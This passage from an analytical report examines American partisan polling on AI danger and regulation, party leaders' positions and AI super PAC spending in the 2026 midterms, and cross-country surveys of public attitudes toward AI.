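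Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. In a survey of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The parties were further apart on data centres, with 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans in favour of limiting their construction.

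*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, has the smallest party gap on a policy question. Asked what they prioritised most on AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation. The published results do not name a sponsor, so readers cannot tell whether a campaign group paid for the poll. Tech Brew cites research by the AI Policy Institute as further evidence of agreement, but the institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Such groups can choose which poll questions to ask and which results to publish, even if they conduct the interviews honestly.

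The question about safety versus innovation also left out the possible downsides of choosing safety, such as higher prices, fewer jobs in data centres or a Chinese lead in AI. People who chose safety may also care a good deal about innovation. About half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said promoting innovation was a highly important aim for the government, with similar shares in both parties.

The table puts these results side by side. The questions, samples and dates differ, so the rows are not steps in a trend.

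| What pollsters measured | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any concern | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| General mood | More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Intensity | The risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
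| Distrust of companies | Little or no confidence in them | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
| Distrust of government | Little or no confidence in it | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Regulation | The government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
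| Regulation | Regulation should be stricter | 商傳媒 (Reuters/Ipsos), October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Priorities | Safety over innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, no sponsor named | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

On most of these questions, including those about pace and regulation, majorities of both parties give the same answer, though one majority is larger. The exception is the question about how serious the risks are, where a Republican politician who calls AI an emergency would be speaking for fewer than a third of the party's voters. The agreement on pace and regulation is quite unlike opinion on climate change, where only 28% of Republicans now accept that warming has begun.

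Some national majorities are so large that they imply a minimum level of support in each party, even without separate figures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. If a third of respondents were Republicans, and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, 58% of Republicans would still have supported them. The same method is not useful for Quinnipiac's best-known result, that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, because that figure would be possible even if only one Republican in five shared the concern.

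### Why equal concern can hide unequal alarm

Equal shares of each party saw some risk in AI in October 2025, but less than a year later far more Democrats than Republicans called the risks very serious. The difference in wording could be part of the explanation. Nearly everyone agrees with a mild enough statement, so the parties have little room to differ on it.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, with the Democratic curve shifted far enough toward worry to produce YouGov's 53% for Democrats and 29% for Republicans. If 84% of Republicans said yes to a milder question, about 95% of Democrats would too. The gap would then be 11 points instead of 24, even though the underlying difference between the parties was the same.

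But Eom and colleagues found a gap of 1 point on the mild question, where the model predicts 11. The model is even further off for the stronger answers. Given that 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two, it predicts that about 71% of Democrats would, but only 49% did. The mild question does not seem to have hidden a difference in alarm between the parties in the Wisconsin poll, since their stronger answers barely differed either.

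The two polls therefore differ in more than intensity, for at least three possible reasons. One is that opinion changed in the eleven months between them. Clearer Thinking also found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in October 2025, so the Wisconsin result is less likely to have been a fluke. Since then, Democrats may have become more alarmed, Republicans less so, or both.

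The wording may be another reason. The Wisconsin poll asked how risky AI would be for society, which could bring to mind anything from fake videos to lost jobs. Someone can expect all of these and still not call the risks very serious. The Wisconsin report also labels the top two answers inconsistently, as "mostly risky" and "very risky" in one table but "very" and "extremely" in others. If the milder labels are correct, many people whom the report counts as highly worried may have been only moderately worried.

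Third, some people may have answered YouGov as supporters of a party. Trump had just dismissed warnings about AI, so a Republican who called the risks very serious would have contradicted him. Under Zaller's model, this would affect attentive Republicans first. YouGov could check by comparing Republicans who knew what Trump had said with those who did not.

Age probably explains little of the partisan gap. Young adults lean toward the Democrats, and in Pew's surveys the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. But the Wisconsin poll found a large difference between age groups but not between parties. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% chose one of the two strongest answers on risk to society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Given the parties' current age makeup, a difference of that size would add only a point or two to a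 partisan gap.

Worry about jobs could explain more of the gap between the parties. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. A Democrat who calls AI's risks very serious may be thinking of unemployment rather than loss of control. The gap could then come partly from people's interests instead of group loyalty, which would make it weaker evidence about whether the parties could agree on a system that endangered everyone.

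### Whether the gap has widened

Pollsters can show whether opinion has changed only by repeating a question in the same words. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, and its September poll found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The September question was about a much worse outcome, so the two figures don't show that concern fell, and the 73% is more surprising than the difference between them.

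The best evidence that liberals and conservatives have diverged on AI danger itself is YouGov's question about AI causing the end of humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, liberals went from being 3 points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more concerned, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. The partisan gap on climate change also grew at first mostly because Democrats' views shifted, and Republican belief fell later, so conservatives may not stay as concerned about AI as they are now.

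The two measurements were also three years apart, so liberals may have become more concerned long before Trump and Obama spoke in September 2026. The change is therefore weak evidence for the influence of party leaders. Another YouGov survey, from March 2026, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that technology would end the human race. It doesn't show when liberals became more concerned about AI, because the question covered any technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and the comparison was between parties instead of ideologies.

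YouGov appears not to have published a later result from its question about AI ending humanity, so it isn't yet clear whether the gap has widened since September. The gap on regulation was stable earlier in the year, going from 24 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its question in June and July with 1,320 people, the share who said the government had done too little rose to 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans.

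Polling from November is mostly about Trump. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved. In September's AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved and 31% approved. The two polls suggest little overall change, since 32% of those who gave an opinion approved in both. Disapproval was 11 points lower in November, but far more people gave no opinion. The polls used different samples, and these figures don't show what happened within each party.

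### Which party voters trust to handle AI

In 2026, American voters did not agree on which party would handle AI better. If AI danger had become a Democratic cause, as climate change did, most would presumably have expected Democrats to handle it better. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between the parties, and 51% chose Democrats and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage.

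Many voters seem to have no preference between the parties on AI. When AP-NORC allowed people to say that they trusted neither party on AI, 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. NBC News found something similar in March. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reported that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that voters did not trust either party to handle the technology. When a poll offers only two parties, many people may just name the one they usually support.

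The Annenberg survey shows how easily party loyalty can shape people's answers about AI. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight areas of policy. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. Annenberg's researchers stressed that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points larger. Americans divide over AI almost as sharply as over immigration when a question names Trump, even though majorities of both parties agree that the government has done too little about it.

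Republicans are less certain about Trump's AI policy than about his overall performance. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job and almost none were unsure. On his AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. In October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Many Republicans may therefore still be open to persuasion, by Trump or by Republicans who disagree with him.

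### Whether views of today's AI predict views of a dangerous system

These polls may be a poor guide to what Americans would think of an AI system that threatened human control, because respondents may be thinking of chatbots, data centres and jobs. Pew asks about AI "in daily life". Eom and colleagues gave people a description of AI whose examples included self-driving cars, apps that recognise faces in photographs, and film recommendations. A person could find all of these harmless and still be terrified of a system that nobody could switch off.

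Quinnipiac's polls support this objection. In September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. A question about daily life is probably a poor measure of worry about rogue agents, though it's also possible that the warnings did not worry people. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so.

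Few Americans have had to think hard about losing control of AI. In another 2026 poll, Fox News found that concern about AI had risen but was still far below concern about inflation or health care, each of which worried more than 80% of voters a great deal. A crisis can change both how much people care about an issue and how they vote. Discussing AI polling, the director of political data at the magazine The Argument made a comparison with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that ending the right to abortion was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

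The objection applies less to polls that asked directly about catastrophe. YouGov asked about AI ending humanity, and Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. YouGov's question has the clearest breakdown by political outlook, and the side that was more worried is the same one as in polls about AI in general. That suggests that people's views of today's AI and of a future catastrophe are connected, though proving it would require asking the same people both kinds of question.

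The agreement that AP-NORC found on keeping AI under human control is also weak evidence that the parties agree about the danger. Fox News found even stronger agreement on a related question, with at least nine in ten voters in each party wanting a human to make the final decision on any military strike that could kill people. But hardly anyone would argue against either aim, and a person can support both without believing that humans are at risk of losing control.

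Most people could not examine a dangerous AI system for themselves, so whether they believed it was dangerous would depend partly on their existing trust in companies and the government. If OpenAI said that one of its systems was under control and outside researchers disagreed, Republicans might be more willing than Democrats to believe OpenAI, because they have a better opinion of the company. If OpenAI itself warned of the danger, the same trust might lead Republicans to act sooner than Democrats. Present attitudes could therefore affect how people respond, but they don't show which party would be more afraid.

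Trust in the government is a less reliable guide, because the parties can switch sides when the presidency changes hands, as they did after 2024. Under a Democratic president, Republicans could doubt an official assurance that a system is safe while Democrats believe it.

If present attitudes predict little, as the objection holds, then neither a 24-point gap over how serious the risks are nor the agreement that AI needs stricter regulation shows whether the parties would divide or unite in a crisis. Americans had no established party positions on COVID-19 in January 2020 but had divided by late March. The polls make premise 2 more likely than it seemed in the summer of 2025, when the parties were equally concerned. They are much weaker evidence about premise 3, because no poll has yet shown how supporters of either party respond to clear proof that an AI system is escaping human control.

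## Where party leaders, factions and campaign money stand on AI danger

How Americans would respond to proof that AI is dangerous depends partly on what their leaders tell them. In the summer of 2025, the parties in Congress had not yet taken opposite sides on AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The House had passed the provision in May as a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it, partly to protect children, as well as musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Other Republicans objected to Washington overruling the states, while many Democrats wanted to keep state protections for consumers.

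The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once the ban was clearly going to fail. The vote was also about who should regulate AI, and a senator could vote either way without believing that AI might escape human control.

A few weeks earlier, New York legislators had voted on the RAISE Act, a bill closer to that danger. It required the largest AI developers to have plans for preventing disasters, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 people. In the state Senate, all 21 Republicans who voted supported the bill, as did every Democrat but one. Assembly Republicans split almost evenly, while Democrats were solidly in favour. Many Republicans were evidently willing to vote for a law about catastrophic risk before national leaders had taken sides.

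### The fight over state laws

In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to pursue what the Senate had refused to approve. He told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier argue that the order made the parties' positions clearer by putting the president on the side of industry lobbyists and against the groups that had spent years campaigning for state laws. But they also complained, in March 2026, that few leaders were taking a strong stand.

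A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so supporters of a single national standard still needed Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan had helped write it.

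A Senate draft in September went further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws.

Combining federal AI safety rules with the cancellation of state laws in one bill can divide people who agree about the danger. A Democrat who wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model may still vote against the bill because it cancels New York's law and leaves enforcement to an administration they distrust. A Republican who doubts the danger may vote for it because it gets rid of state rules. The vote would look like a party split over AI danger, but much of the disagreement would be about who gets to regulate.

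### September 2026

The most prominent call for a slowdown in September came from within the AI industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said companies should slow the development of AI so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed, according to the Associated Press article *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Basu adds that Google's leaders were making similar calls.

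Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", who he said were bringing up things that would not happen. But he began the same sentence by saying "We can put guardrails", which hinted that he might accept some rules. He argued mainly that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead.

Some of Trump's allies in venture capital suspected that the leading companies were warning of AI's dangers to win regulations that suited them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, repeated David Sacks's argument that the companies could slow down without help from Washington. He rejected an emergency moratorium, though he told an interviewer that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

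Barack Obama advised Democrats to make AI a campaign issue. At an event with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, he recommended having plans for safety and for protecting children, and concrete answers about where people would lose jobs. This campaign message covered much more than loss of control, and it clearly signaled to voters in both parties that AI safety was a Democratic cause.

Republicans soon received a more complicated cue from Trump, who on 29 September signed an agreement with Amodei, Musk, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally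 binding", but it had no legal force. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

With the agreement, a Republican voter could support outside audits of AI companies without contradicting Trump, sixteen days after he dismissed the warnings. The text also said that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. It is still easy to be cynical about the agreement, because Trump signed it five weeks before an election, the companies were already taking some of the steps, and on the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

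### Divisions within each party

Some Republicans, including allies of Trump, wanted stronger action than this. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing. Hale (2026) reported in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* that Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, was calling for more oversight of AI. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had persuaded him.

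John Thune, the Senate majority leader and a Republican, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. This is probably the best evidence that Republicans had no single position, because Thune was a party leader with a lot to lose by quarrelling with Trump. Another Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Companies would control the switch instead of the government, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy's bill suggests that a Republican can take the danger seriously and still want to keep the government out.

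Democrats disagreed mostly about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

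A testing rule would let a company carry on if it passes, whereas supporters of a ban think that no test available today would make superintelligence safe enough to build. Some might vote against a testing bill because it could make a dangerous project look respectable, while others might accept it as a first step.

Some Democrats also feared that hostility to technology would lose votes. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes a report that Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, wrote for the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group. Vorland cites a November 2025 poll in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. His argument was about winning elections, so a Democrat could accept it and still be very worried about losing control of AI.

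These divisions helped prevent legislation before the election. Kennedy said that passing a broader AI bill by then "would be impossible". By late September, only a weak measure on electricity costs had a realistic chance of passing, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### What each faction fears

Party labels hide many of these disagreements. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the people trying to influence AI policy into six groups, three of which spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The AI safety group thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants both parties to take up the issue. The "AI populists" think the problem is who controls the technology, and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. The "tech right" expects AI to bring abundance and thinks regulation would protect the biggest companies and help China.

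The things that would ease each group's fear often have little to do with loss of control. The table organises the groups by fear instead of by name, and its last two columns are judgments.

| Main fear | Who expresses it | What might satisfy them | Likely effect on the danger of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Safety campaigners, Amodei, Hawley | Proof that people can control advanced AI, or a halt until they can | Reduces it |
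| Corporate power | Progressives and right-wing populists | Breaking up AI companies or taking them into public ownership | Uncertain |
| Lost jobs | Unions and workers | Compensation, or limits on replacing people | Small |
| Local harm from data centers | Residents of both parties | Building them elsewhere | Small |
| Regulation | Technology investors | A light national law that overrides state laws | Increases it if the state laws were stricter |
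| China winning | Trump and his advisers | Keeping the American lead | Increases it if companies take more risks to stay ahead |

An essay in The Nation (2026) shows that a remedy for one of the first two fears may not address the other. It supports Sanders's proposed national moratorium on data centers and argues that the country should eventually nationalise the AI industry. Nationalisation would take AI away from billionaires, but a government can also lose control of an AI system.

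Opposition to data centers united some conservatives and liberals. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes protests against data centers organised by Humans First, a group chaired by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. Liberals with anti-Trump signs joined in. Conservative outlets disowned the group, and a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. Democrats also disagreed among themselves in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul paused data center construction for one year but a progressive state senator wanted three.

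None of this requires anyone to think AI is dangerous. A farmer worried about the water supply will be happy if a company builds its data center in the next state, or in another country, as Trump suggested might happen if opposition continued. That move doesn't help someone who fears loss of control, because the same AI system will run wherever the computers are. The alliance could still slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but it would probably do little to get politicians to accept that a particular AI system had become a threat.

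A Democratic primary in New York City showed unusually clearly that AI safety and opposition to data centers are separate causes. Alex Bores and Micah Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, but only Lasher supported a moratorium on data centers, according to a report republished by Encode. AI safety donors favoured Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, but Lasher won. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested afterwards that the industry might have been better off supporting Bores.

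### What the campaign money bought

Most of the money in that primary came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, and its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

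*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Fortune (2026) puts total spending on that contest at $27 million, probably because it counts more groups. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies behind the money that he would not take his cues from either.

Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

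Estimates of total spending vary with what people count. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, but about $170 million of the $250 million came from the crypto industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs alone at $79 million, across 68 seats. Gage's total is $72.3 million, and $44.4 million of it came from groups that wanted stricter rules. Most of the AI money was therefore spent to elect people who would restrain the industry, so it's misleading to say that voters rejected AI money in general.

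The next table shows how the candidates Gage names fared in the general election. It leaves out Leading the Future's other wins, which were in safe seats. The third group, Alliance for a Better Future, favours AI and backs Republicans.

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | 0 won, 3 lost |

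These results matched the candidates' parties almost perfectly but had little relation to the source of the money. All five Democrats won, and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry network, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by the safety network.

Donors did not always back candidates who shared their views. Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million to help Mike Rogers, who had called for a slowdown. The group may have cared more about keeping a Republican seat, or it may not have believed him.

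Groups backed by AI populists appeared to do best, succeeding in all 11 of their attempts to defeat a candidate. Two of the groups targeted the same candidate, Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so the groups opposed only ten people, nine of them Republicans.

### Why the Democratic wave makes the results hard to read

Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and took control of both chambers. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and this was an unusually bad year for it. Many of the Republicans whom AI groups opposed would have lost anyway.

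The defeat of all nine Republicans targeted by the populists is weak evidence that the AI spending worked. If each had a 90% chance of losing without any AI spending, and their results were independent, there would still be a 39% chance of all nine losing (0.9⁹). The true chance would be higher, because the same national mood affected them all. Comparing these Republicans with others in similar districts where no AI group had spent anything would provide better evidence.

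Similarly, the four Republicans backed by Public First may have lost just because they were Republicans, so their defeat doesn't show that conservative voters dislike candidates who take AI danger seriously. But an ambitious Republican who sees that these candidates and Rogers lost despite support from safety groups may wrongly decide that the issue is not worth a quarrel with Trump.

Democrats could make a similar mistake about their victories. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found candidates in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. That is plausible, particularly in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat a Republican she called "Data Center Darline", even though Leading the Future's groups spent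 $4.8 million on her opponent. But Democrats also won many seats where AI was not a major issue.

Votes on local data centers are easier to interpret because ballot measures have no party label. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 measures in ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio. Many Republicans must have voted with them. But campaigners put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so the results probably exaggerate how unpopular data centers are nationally. The results are also very weak evidence of what voters think about AI danger.

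### What the parties have done since the election

Senate Democrats began to argue about AI almost immediately, during Van Hollen's challenge to their leader, Chuck Schumer. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men. Hickenlooper (2026) asked them to make AI safety one of the party's three priorities, along with affordability and accountability, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Hickenlooper is a moderate, so his openness to a ban suggests that the party's two wings were moving closer together.

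Hickenlooper also wrote that a new Senate committee on AI would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Someone worried about loss of control might welcome the committee but regret this reason for it, because it gives Republicans grounds to treat the committee as a campaign device. Van Hollen's reply was less partisan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he promised to advance bills with support from both parties, including mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, and to set up a joint committee with Republicans.

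The contest for Senate leader was still open on 30 November, when *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) urged the next leader to work in public. It blamed Schumer for holding much of the Senate's earlier work on AI behind closed doors. Democrats will gain the power to demand documents and testimony when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations Democrats have announced, which range from AI companies and data centers to the White House's ties with the industry. Hearings on how companies test their systems could inform both parties, but Republicans will have more reason to dismiss the hearings if most of them are about Trump's friends.

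Some Republicans wanted to compete on the issue. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued two days after the election that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could win by 2028 if they wrote Trump's September agreement into law (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

Spicer had in mind a contest over what political scientists call a valence issue, such as corruption, where nearly all voters want the same thing and the parties compete over who can deliver it. Climate change in the United States became a position issue, on which the parties want different things. If AI safety becomes a valence issue, party competition could help, because each party would try to look more serious about the danger. Spicer's advice and the Republican plans from Thune and Kennedy point in that direction, but Trump's remarks in Ireland point the other way.

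### How divided the parties are

At the end of 2026, the parties were divided over AI mainly among their leaders, and mainly over whether the government should force companies to act. Trump preferred voluntary promises, while Democratic leaders wanted binding rules. Republicans disagreed with one another as much as with Democrats about whether the danger was real. Democrats argued mostly about the remedy, which is easier to settle than whether the danger exists.

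This makes premise 2 partly true for politicians. The division is newer and less complete than the one over climate change, but it has grown since the 99-1 vote. The election may have widened it without changing anyone's mind, because Rogers and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported will not be in the next Congress.

Democrats cannot pass a law over Trump's objections without many Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators. Hawley, Kennedy and Thune have each supported some kind of AI rule, so a modest testing bill that Trump would sign could plausibly pass. A ban on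 superintelligence would probably need 11 Republican senators willing to defy him.

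## How fear of AI differs between countries

An American law would not stop a company in another country from building a dangerous AI system. Other governments would have to recognise the danger too, and public opinion could make that easier or harder. In recent surveys, Americans are among the most worried about AI, while people in several Asian countries are much less worried. But the surveys mostly ask about AI in daily life or consumer products, so they are only indirect evidence of how countries would respond to a system that was escaping human control.

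### Worried countries and hopeful ones

In 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, its question about whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly interviewed by telephone or in person, and 5,023 Americans. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The table shows ten of the countries.

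| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
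| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Americans, Australians, Canadians and Britons were more worried than the median, but so were Italians, Brazilians and Greeks. People in the four Asian countries in the table were less worried, but not much more enthusiastic. Indonesians were more than twice as likely to be mainly concerned as mainly excited.

The research company Ipsos found a sharper contrast when it asked about products and services that use AI. In its 2024 survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again found people in Asia and Latin America more positive on average. Overall, about as many people were excited by AI as were nervous about it, and many were both.

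A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to pay for it, covered 47 countries, more than Pew's or Ipsos's. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They questioned more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In advanced economies 39% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

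Wealth may explain part of this pattern, since people in poorer countries may have more to gain from any growth AI brings. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* suggests this explanation, and reports that the difference remained after the researchers accounted for age and education. Among emerging economies, it found the most consistently positive attitudes in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because people in Norway, Singapore and Switzerland were fairly positive too.

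### Why the figures are hard to compare

Ipsos interviews people online, and cautions that its samples in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. This could make a country look more hopeful about AI than it is. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 20% of Greeks who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. A survey that reached only the almost constant users would place Greece near South Korea instead of near the United States.

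Pew, which interviewed Brazilians in person, found them almost as worried about AI as Americans, but Ipsos counts Latin America among the hopeful regions. The way the surveys were conducted may explain part of this difference. The questions also differ, and someone can expect more benefits than drawbacks from AI products while feeling more concerned than excited about AI in general.

About a quarter of Indians in the Pew survey chose none of the three options, probably because many had heard little about AI. This partly explains India's low level of concern. Among those who did choose an option, about 26% were mainly concerned, close to the figure for Japan.

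People in different countries also use rating scales differently. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through online panels in December 2025. Chinese participants rated every proposed AI rule more highly than other participants did. The researchers attribute this more to how people in China tend to answer surveys than to stronger support for the rules. Chinese answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of 1.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.97 in India.

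Because of such habits, a country's place in a ranking can depend on the choice of statistic. After the researchers adjusted for differences in age, income, education and attitudes, average support for regulation was 0.3 points lower in China than in Britain. Yet Chinese participants were more likely than British ones to choose 5 or above. Both can be true if many Chinese participants agreed moderately and few agreed strongly.

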